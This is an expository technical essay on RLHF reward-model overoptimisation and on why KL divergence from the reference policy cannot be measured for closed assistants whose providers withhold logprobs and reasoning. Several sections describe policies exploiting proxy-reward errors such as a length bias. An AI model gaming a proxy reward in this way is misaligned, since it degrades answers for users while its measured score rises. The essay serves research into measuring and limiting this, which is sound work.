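# Why KL divergence from the reference policy cannot be used to measure optimisation strength in closed AI assistants

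## Overoptimisation curves and the quantity on their horizontal axis

An AI assistant begins as a language model that predicts text, and its developer then trains it further so that people like its answers. Much of this training raises a score that stands in for human approval. At first the answers improve along with the score, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. To locate that point, researchers need to measure how much optimisation a model has undergone, and they usually use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the model that the training started from. A laboratory that has both models can track this divergence throughout training. Outsiders can't do this for a closed assistant, because the developer keeps its weights private and everyone else can use it only through an app or a programming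 interface (API). Even if the developer published the divergence, it would be hard to interpret.

### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers, which researchers call a policy. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

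Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a policy on human judgements in a way that later work has largely kept. They started from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts; the name for this imitation stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then showed hired labellers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 such comparisons. On these they trained a reward model, which is a copy of a fine-tuned model with an extra output that gives a single number for a post and a summary. The training loss for one comparison is

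−log σ( r(better) − r(worse) )

where r is that number and σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the summary that the labeller chose has much the higher score. After training, a gap between two scores therefore works as a prediction of which summary a labeller would pick.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring summaries more probable, over and over. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the bare score, though. For a post x and a summary y they used

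R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) )

where p is the policy in training, q is the fine-tuned model it started from, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A summary loses reward if it has become much more probable than it was under q. Part of the purpose was to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data. The frozen model q is the reference policy, and an SFT model still typically fills that place, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes.

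Developers hold the policy back from a higher score because the reward model is only a proxy for the labellers, with limited capacity and a limited number of comparisons to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs was biased towards long summaries. When labellers improved a summary with a small edit that also shortened it, the larger reward model gave the edited version the higher score only 62.6% of the time, while other human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time. An error like this does little harm as long as the policy's summaries resemble the training data, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more probable, including those that score well because of the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) states more generally that if an unwanted trait is overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring answers, stronger optimisation makes the trait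 more common.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model really has become better at earning the reward model's score, but that score was never quite the right target.

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with varying amounts of optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with human preference.

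### KL divergence

The axis on which those policies differ comes from the penalty term above. Averaged over answers drawn from the trained policy p, the log ratio in that term is the KL divergence from the reference policy q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible answers y. Suppose that a prompt allows only two answers, A and B, and that the reference policy gives each of them a probability of 0.5. After training, A has 0.9 and B has 0.1. Then

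KL = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero only when the two policies are identical. Swapping the policies changes the result (to 0.511 nats in this case), so the divergence isn't an ordinary distance. Researchers in this literature conventionally put the trained policy first. For real answers, the sum has too many terms to write out, so they estimate it from samples.

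*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, gives an intuition for the size of a nat. If we sample answers from the reference policy until one falls in a chosen set, and keep only that one, the KL divergence of this procedure from the reference policy is the negative log of the set's probability. A set with half of the probability gives a divergence of 0.69 nats. At 10 nats, the procedure keeps only answers of a kind that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 tries.

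The same post gives a rule of thumb that, in the settings OpenAI had studied, such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The rule is rough because the turning point depends on the reward model. The final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues reached 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion), and labellers still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. Those policies were trained against a later reward model, which had learned from more comparisons than the one the researchers used in their overoptimisation test.

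Plots of overoptimisation often use the square root of KL as the horizontal axis. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL during training, and the two-answer case shows why this is expected for small changes. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a KL of 0.020 nats, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0.082, about four times as much. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the average reward rises by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, roughly in proportion to √KL.

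The gain in average reward also has a ceiling that grows with the square root of KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result relating KL to differences in probability, to show that if rewards lie between 0 and M, the average reward can't rise by more than M√(KL/2). With M at 1 and a KL of 0.368 nats, the ceiling is 0.43, and the actual gain in the example is 0.4. A small KL therefore does limit how much training can have changed the average reward. Above 2 nats, the ceiling is higher than M and places no further limit on the gain, and the figures of 10, 14 and 18 nats are all well above that.

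### The curves of 2022

Human labels are expensive, and a smooth curve requires a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They kept a tenth of these synthetic comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the KL divergence grew.

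The researchers first fine-tuned each GPT-3 policy for two passes over human-written demonstrations, then measured KL from the resulting model. Zero on their horizontal axis therefore represents the fine-tuned model rather than the raw pretrained one, and the plot leaves out the changes that supervised fine-tuning had already made.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly with the explicit KL penalty set to zero so that the policy could drift. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training at all: draw n answers from the starting policy, score them with the proxy, and keep the highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation. With d standing for √KL, the gold reward R followed

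best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where the starting policy has a gold reward of 0 by definition. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it.

The best-of-n form expands to αd − βd². When d is small, the squared term is negligible and gold reward rises in proportion to d. The loss, βd², grows faster than the gain, αd, so gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL. In the reinforcement-learning form, the loss grows only a little faster than the gain, by a factor of log d, so gold reward falls more gently after its peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to its starting level at e times that d, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose this form because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives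 they tried, but it can't be right close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Early in optimisation, a higher proxy score usually means a better answer, because the proxy learned from comparisons of similar answers. But any proxy contains noise, and choosing the top scorers selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score. If quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent and either normal or small, this effect can slow the rise in gold reward but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to a shift in the answers themselves. As optimisation continues, the answers look less and less like those in the proxy's training data, and rules that held there stop holding. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will reward length without limit,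 past the point where extra length helps anyone. This explanation is plausible and fits the curves, but it is an interpretation of α and β, and the experiments did not isolate the two causes.

One of the paper's sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, it was a passage about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose again to 0.55. Scores on single prompts are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

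The strongest evidence for the fitted forms is that the best-of-n curve, which Gao and colleagues chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They also found that larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline set in later, and that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. The two sizes of policy peaked at almost the same KL. The main weakness comes from the synthetic set-up. The gold model is itself a reward model, so the plots cannot show any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also did nearly all of the work on a single set of instruction prompts.

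These are still the standard curves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites them for its schematic drawing, in which the learned reward keeps rising with "optimization strength" while true preference levels off or drops. Gao and colleagues were more careful about what their horizontal axis measures, since reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce a comparable effect.

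### The KL of best-of-n

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues had to measure KL with the two models in hand. For best-of-n they computed it from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If all the answers that the starting policy might give are ranked by proxy score, each has a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n answers falls at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio between the two policies is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats, 1,000 give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10.0. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching a large KL with best-of-n takes very many samples.

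For several years papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that answers are spread continuously over the percentiles, so that no two samples coincide. This assumption fails when there are only two possible answers. If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, best-of-16 gives the better one almost every time. A policy that always gave the better answer would have a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, so the true value for best-of-n stays below 0.69 however large n is. The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

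How much this matters depends on the probability of the most likely answer. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny when n²δ is far below 1. A reply of several sentences will probably meet that condition for moderate n, because any exact wording is very unlikely, but short factual replies won't. When Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, was given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around n = 20. Mroueh extended the result to a wider class of generative models in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). Both that paper and Aminian and colleagues treat the same expression as a bound.

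So the best-of-n points in the 2022 curves may sit somewhat too far to the right. Correcting them would not remove the rise and fall, and Beirami and colleagues point out that it could only make best-of-n look better, since best-of-n would reach a given reward at the same KL or less. But even in a laboratory, with the starting policy available and no training involved, a KL figure can be an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value.

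An outsider who sees these curves will want to know how far along the horizontal axis a deployed commercial assistant sits. Its vertical position can't be measured, because no one has a gold reward model for what the assistant's users want. The horizontal position seems easier to find, since it is a comparison of two sets of probabilities, and Lambert describes researchers watching it closely during ordinary training runs.

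## What must be known to compute the divergence

### From whole answers to tokens

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so the log ratio between two models is a sum over the same tokens:

log( p(y|x) / q(y|x) ) = Σ log( p(yₜ|hₜ) / q(yₜ|hₜ) )

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and hₜ is the prompt x and the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and the reference gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The three log ratios are 0.405, 0 and 0.693, which add up to 1.099. Multiplying the probabilities first gives the same result, since 0.36/0.12 = 3 and log 3 = 1.099.

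Averaging both sides over answers from the trained policy gives the chain rule for KL divergence. The whole-answer KL equals the expected sum of token-level KLs, each of which compares the two models' distributions over the next token after the same preceding text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that the chain rule samples this preceding text from whichever model comes first in the divergence, so here the trained policy has to write it.

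The KL for a single token is easy to compute exactly, because it is a sum over a finite vocabulary. The KL for a whole answer is a sum over every possible answer, which has too many terms to compute exactly. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, count the possible answers as V to the power T, where V is the vocabulary size and T is the maximum answer length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 300 tokens give 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible answers.

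### The procedure and its inputs

Researchers therefore work from samples, and Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his book, gives the core of the procedure in a few lines of code. In words:

1. Give the trained policy a prompt and let it generate an answer, drawing each token from its own probabilities.
2. Run the policy once over the finished answer and pick out the log-probability (logprob) that it gives to each token.
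3. Run the reference over the same prompt and answer, and pick out its logprobs for the same tokens. The reference writes nothing of its own.
4. Add up each model's logprobs and subtract the reference's total from the policy's.
5. Repeat for many prompts and answers, and average the differences.

To compute the divergence, an evaluator needs the prompts, answers sampled from the trained policy, the settings used to generate those answers, and the logprobs that both the policy and the reference assign to their tokens. A laboratory routinely has all of these during training. If any one is missing, the evaluator either cannot compute the divergence or computes a different quantity.

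The samples have to come from the trained policy. In the earlier two-answer example, the log ratio is 0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, and the policy's own answers, 90% of them A, average to the correct 0.368. If an evaluator instead used text written by people who choose A 70% of the time, the average would be −0.07, which is impossible because a KL divergence is never negative. Software libraries often use a modified formula that never goes negative, so the result is still wrong but no longer has a negative sign to reveal the mistake. According to the documentation for one such function, PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction when the text comes from any other source.

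If the text comes from a slightly older checkpoint of the policy, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older checkpoint. This gives the correct average but requires the older checkpoint's probabilities too. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) compares models through the log-likelihoods they assign to text, which ranks pairs of models without giving the exact divergence. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with sampled KL, or 0.83 in an experiment with 24 models, but the method still needs probabilities from both models.

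Without the policy's logprobs, an evaluator has only text. In principle, the evaluator could estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often that answer recurs. But if each of an answer's 300 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the exact answer recurs about once in 10²⁹ tries, so counting is impractical for all but very short replies. Whether an outsider can get the logprobs directly depends on the provider.

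The policy's logprobs without the reference's give the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are. In the two-answer case this is 0.325 nats. The average negative logprob under the reference is 0.693, and the KL divergence is the difference, 0.368. If the reference had already given A a probability of 0.9, the divergence would be zero, but the entropy would still be 0.325. Entropy alone therefore does not measure how far training has moved a model. An evaluator can run another model in step 3, but the result is then the divergence from that model. The substitute must also divide text into the same tokens as the policy, so that the logprobs from steps 2 and 3 can be compared.

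The prompt has to be complete as well as typical. Developers often place hidden instructions before the user's message, and the assistant's probabilities depend on them. If an evaluator runs the reference without those instructions, the log ratio reflects both the training and the missing instructions.

Sampling settings such as temperature are easy to overlook. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a token, and at a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable one. In the two-answer case, the same weights can give three different figures. The divergence between the two sets of ordinary probabilities is 0.368 nats. At temperature zero the policy would answer A every time, and an evaluator who scored those answers with the ordinary probabilities would report log(0.9/0.5), or 0.588 nats. The divergence of the assistant as it runs at that setting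 from the ordinary reference is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, for a widely used training library, describes a similar problem with top-k sampling, where the model chooses only among its k most probable tokens. The chosen tokens can have lower probabilities under the policy than under the reference, which makes the measured KL negative. The remedy is to record the probabilities the sampler used, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, specifies that these must include temperature and other transformations. Zhang notes that even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model assign different probabilities to the same token, because of differences in numerical precision and low-level code. The measured divergence can therefore be above zero before any training.

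### How noisy the estimate is

With all five inputs, the plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, but it is noisy. In the two-answer case, a single sampled answer gives either 0.588 or −1.609, and neither is close to the true divergence of 0.368. With ten answers, the estimate is negative about 7% of the time, which happens whenever three or more of them are B. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, and reducing it to 0.01 nats in this example takes about 4,300 answers.

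Negative estimates are awkward during training, so many libraries use a variant proposed by John Schulman, which adds q/p − 1 to each log ratio. The extra term averages to zero, so in theory the estimate stays unbiased, and the sum is never negative. In the example, A now contributes 0.143 and B contributes 2.391, and the weighted average is still 0.368. The standard deviation for one answer is 0.67, compared with 0.66 for the plain version, so the variant removes the negative values here but does not reduce the noise.

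Whether Schulman's variant helps depends on how far apart the models are. Tang and Munos simulated choices among 100 options and found it more accurate than the plain estimate. Amini and colleagues applied it to whole answers from a real language model and got much worse results. They took a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that had already been trained on film reviews, and trained it further to write positive ones. They then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. The plain estimate averaged 6.76 nats, while Schulman's variant averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, about 16 times that of the plain estimate. The variant does badly here because it uses the ratio q/p. A negative review that was quite likely before this further training may be extremely unlikely afterwards, so the ratio is enormous on the rare occasions when the policy writes one. Amini and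 colleagues attributed the low average to numerical instability in computing the ratio.

They propose a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, named after a theorem about reducing variance by replacing a random quantity with its conditional average. The policy still writes the answer, but at each position the evaluator computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, instead of the plain method's log ratio for the one token the policy chose. This removes the noise from the choice of that token but keeps the noise from the preceding text. If A and B were single-token answers, one sample would give exactly 0.368. No term can be negative, so the total can't be either.

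| Answers per prompt | Plain estimate (nats) | Rao–Blackwellised estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.11 |
| 5 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations from the GPT-2 experiment by Amini and colleagues. With one answer per prompt, the new estimator roughly halves the variance, so an evaluator could get the same precision from the plain estimator by sampling about twice as many answers. Each entry is an average over all 512 prompts, so a standard deviation of 0.16 implies a standard deviation of around 3.6 nats for single answers, more than half of the divergence itself.

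Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that their estimator never has a higher variance than the plain one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the earlier paper, gives a counterexample. Variance can rise because a high log ratio at one token can offset a low one later in the answer, and averaging each position separately can lose that cancellation. For the losses and divergences that Re and colleagues tested, though, the method lowered variance in every configuration, and in the best case one sample was as informative as 17 plain ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that the estimator was more computationally demanding and brought no measurable gain, although it used the estimator to train a model rather than to measure one.

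The plain method requires access to one logprob per token from each model, whereas the Rao–Blackwellised method requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Zhang says that storing all of these takes a lot of space, and analyses a shortcut that keeps the K most probable tokens and merges the rest into a single category. The shortcut never overestimates the divergence, and the amount it misses is exactly the divergence within the merged category. Suppose both models give one token a probability of 0.9, and the other two tokens have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 in the policy but 0.01 and 0.09 in the reference. The true divergence is 0.176 nats, but if we keep only the top token and merge the other two, the estimate is zero.

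### Estimating the value and enforcing the penalty

An unbiased estimate of the divergence can still be unsuitable for training, because differentiating it can give a biased estimate of the divergence's gradient. The trained policy determines both the log ratio and which answers are sampled, but differentiating the estimate accounts only for the policy's effect on the log ratio.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested how the choice and placement of the KL estimate affect training. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with the initial model as the reference. They put either the plain estimate (K1) or Schulman's variant (K3) in the reward or directly in the training loss. Both are unbiased estimates of the KL divergence, but only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient, and it produced the best models. K1 in the loss has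 a gradient that averages to zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and training became unstable under several settings. K3 in the reward made training collapse partly or completely at every penalty weight they tried. K3 in the loss, as in the popular algorithm GRPO, was stable but weaker. In relative terms, with a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on average with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss on mathematics tests, and 19% higher on questions from college physics, chemistry and biology.

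An outsider can't reliably infer the divergence that training produced from the penalty weight in a published recipe, so someone still has to measure it. Two developers can report the same KL penalty with the same weight and have constrained their models quite differently, depending on which estimator they differentiate. Tang and Munos showed that differentiating K3 pulls the policy towards the reference through the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, and that differentiating K1 doesn't pull it at all.

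### Direction, length and prompts

Even a careful measurement depends on choices that the figure alone does not show, including the direction of the divergence. Swapping the policies in the two-answer case changes the result from 0.368 nats to 0.511. The direction hardly matters when the models are close. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.6, both directions come to 0.020, but at 0.99, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.637 and KL(q ‖ p) is 1.61. As the probability approaches 1, KL(p ‖ q) levels off at 0.693, while KL(q ‖ p) grows without limit because the reference still gives B a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it almost none. Tang and Munos suggest that the two directions behaved alike in their experiments because their lightly trained models stayed close to the reference, and that the choice may matter in long reinforcement-learning runs.

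Some researchers reverse the usual order of the two models in the divergence. In their 2026 study of forgetting, which Lambert describes, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal put the initial model first and measured the divergence on prompts from the new task. Across several kinds of training, it tracked how much the models had forgotten of their earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96. Its values are not comparable to those on the horizontal axis of the 2022 curves, and computing it requires answers sampled from the initial model.

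Length can change the figure by far more. Suppose two models differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token. The whole-answer KL is 6 nats over 300 tokens and 400 nats over 20,000 tokens, which a model may write when it reasons extensively before answering. OpenAI's rule of thumb of about 10 nats came from tasks with short answers, such as summarisation. By that rule, the first case would be safe and the second far beyond the turning point, even though the average difference per token is the same. If training teaches a policy to write longer answers, its whole-answer KL will tend to rise for that reason alone.

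Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.02 in both cases, but it hides how the divergence is spread across tokens. A policy that has learned to refuse might differ from the reference by 6 nats at the opening word and match it everywhere else, which also averages 0.02 over 300 tokens. There are also two ways to take the average. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens and a log ratio of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a log ratio of 9 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.055, while pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.019.

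The divergence depends on the prompts because training changes some answers much more than others. Amini and colleagues plotted separate estimates for a positive, a neutral and a negative opening to a film review, and both the divergence and the noise in the estimates differed between them. A figure for a pair of models is an average over some collection of prompts. If training moved a model by 10 nats on programming questions and by 1 nat on small talk, an even mixture would give 5.5 nats, and a mixture that was 90% small talk would give 1.9.

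Laboratory comparisons avoid the problem by holding the prompts fixed. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training methods by plotting the quality of each policy's answers against its KL divergence from the supervised model. They made a separate plot for each of four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. Within one plot, every policy has the same prompts and the same reference, so equal KL values are comparable. A developer's training log likewise averages KL over the training prompts, and the same two models would probably give a different figure on users' questions.

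## Output probabilities that closed assistants do and do not reveal

Outsiders can see fewer of an assistant's logprobs in October 2026 than they could a year earlier. OpenAI once returned logprobs for both base and tuned models, and Google and xAI also returned them in 2025. All three companies have since restricted or withdrawn them on newer models, and Anthropic does not return them.

### What each provider returns

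Google added logprobs for its Gemini models to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers, on 16 July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explained that developers could get the logprob of each token Gemini chose and of up to 20 of the most probable alternatives. Users later reported in a Google developer forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that this had stopped working overnight for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Requests now failed with the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model". One user found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning logprobs too, but J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. J_Kvt asked whether the change was a bug or a decision. The reply was "WAI" ("working as intended"), and it explained that 3.X models no longer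 return logprobs. A short forum reply is weak evidence of company policy, but it is consistent with the error message from Google's own servers.

xAI has gone the same way. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, a reference page for developers, a request can ask for up to eight alternatives per token, but Grok 4.20 and newer models do not support logprobs. These models ignore the setting without an error, so a developer learns of the restriction only when no numbers arrive. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, surveyed the market, every available xAI model still returned eight logprobs per token.

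Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* guide, for developers who want to run code written for OpenAI's models on Claude, lists the logprobs field as "Ignored" in requests and "Always empty" in responses. This compatibility layer is not Anthropic's main interface, but *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) also names the Claude API as one that does not expose logprobs.

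At OpenAI, access to logprobs depends on whether the model reasons, meaning that it writes out some working before its visible answer. Developers can set how much a model reasons, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the "none" setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, which implies that they return logprobs when reasoning is off. But AI SDK's *OpenAI*, the documentation of a third-party programming library, says that GPT-6 and later models do not support logprobs and that the library strips the setting from requests. OpenAI is the better authority on its own API, although its guide does not state that logprobs are returned when reasoning is off.

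Users had mixed results with the previous generation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, they tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The tests date from March 2026 or later, since OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March. With reasoning off, all the models returned the logprob of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned lists of up to five alternatives, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when a request asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got the error with GPT-5.4 mini. These failures look more like bugs than policy, because OpenAI has a clear message for deliberate refusals: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

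Chauvin and colleagues surveyed the wider market by sending requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers and 500 models. Of the 710 endpoints they reached (each a single model served by a single provider), 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Many of those 164 served open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, whose probabilities anyone can compute by running the model. The survey also predates xAI's withdrawal. The 23% figure therefore probably overstates the share of the newest closed assistants that return logprobs.

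### What a partial list can and cannot supply

The plain KL estimate needs only the chosen token's logprob from the policy, so the logprobs that users got from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off would be enough for the policy's half of the calculation.

Lists of alternatives leave out the tail of the distribution. In one of Dong's examples, Gemini classified the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The logprobs were −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative", or probabilities of 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. These add up to 0.990, so unlisted tokens share the remaining 1%.

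For the Rao–Blackwellised estimate, an evaluator would have to merge these other tokens into one category and lose any divergence within it. Suppose both models give the unseen tokens a total probability of 1%, but the KL divergence between their distributions within those tokens is 3 nats. The estimate then omits 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats per token, or 9 nats over a 300-token answer, which is nearly all of the 10 nats in OpenAI's rule of thumb.

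The plain method avoids this problem only if the provider reports rare tokens accurately. A contributor to another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claimed that OpenAI masks the probability of any sampled token ranked below the top 20. The contributor offered no evidence, and the claim may well be wrong. If it is right, the errors could be large. For example, if a policy samples a token with probability 0.0001 and the API reports 0.001, that token alone makes the log ratio for the whole answer 2.3 nats too high.

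### Hidden reasoning

Suppose OpenAI changed its policy and returned logprobs for the visible answers of its reasoning models. These would still not give the probability of the answer given the prompt, because the answer also depends on the reasoning. If z is the reasoning text, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

with the sum running over every piece of reasoning the model might have written. The API would report log p(y|x, z) for the one piece that it did write.

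An answer's probability given the model's reasoning can differ a lot from its probability across many runs. For example, a prompt might allow two answers, A and B, and the model's reasoning might favour each one half the time. The model then gives the favoured answer with a probability of 0.99. Across many runs, A and B appear equally often. If the reference policy also gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the visible answers have a KL divergence of zero from the reference. But an evaluator who put the reported logprobs into the plain estimate would get 0.637 nats on average. The excess equals the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer, which measures how much the reasoning determines the answer. Mutual information is never negative, so any bias from this mistake is upward.

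A laboratory can avoid the sum by treating the reasoning and the answer as one long text and measuring the divergence over both. An outsider would need the reasoning text, which providers mostly withhold. According to AI SDK, OpenAI's models return their reasoning as summaries. Anthropic's main API can return summarised thinking, but its compatibility layer does not. A summary is a different text from the reasoning, so scoring it with the reference policy would not give the reference probability needed for the ratio. According to Google Cloud's *Reasoning for Grok Models*, customers there get a count of Grok's reasoning tokens but not the text. xAI's own API has a field for the reasoning trace, but the newest Grok models provide no logprobs to go with it.

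Hidden reasoning can also make up most of what the model writes. In one of xAI's sample responses, a Grok model answers "What is 101*3?" with 94 tokens of reasoning followed by 9 tokens of visible text. If the KL divergence from the reference policy were 0.02 nats at every token, the reasoning would account for 1.88 of the total 2.06 nats.

Turning reasoning off removes this obstacle on the models that allow it, but the result then applies only to the model running without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default, and its answers without reasoning will have a different distribution.

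### Estimating the divergence from samples

An outsider can ask an assistant the same question as often as the budget allows, but more answers would not make up for the missing logprobs, even if the outsider had the reference policy. Running the reference policy over the answers would give the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logprob under the reference. The divergence is the cross-entropy minus the assistant's own entropy, and calculating that entropy requires the assistant's logprobs.

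Suppose answers are 200 tokens long, with a cross-entropy of 0.55 nats per token and an entropy of 0.5. The totals are 110 and 100 nats, so the divergence is 10 nats. Overestimating the entropy by 10% would make the divergence look like zero, and underestimating it by 10% would double the estimate.

Counting whole answers is as impractical here as it was for estimating a single answer's probability. With 100 nats of entropy, the assistant has about e¹⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁴³, typical versions of its answer, so a million samples would almost certainly all be different. Giving each sample a probability of one in a million would produce an estimated entropy of 13.8 nats and an estimated divergence of 96 nats, when the true divergence is 10. Some estimators instead use the rate at which answers repeat, but the first repeat would take around e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, answers.

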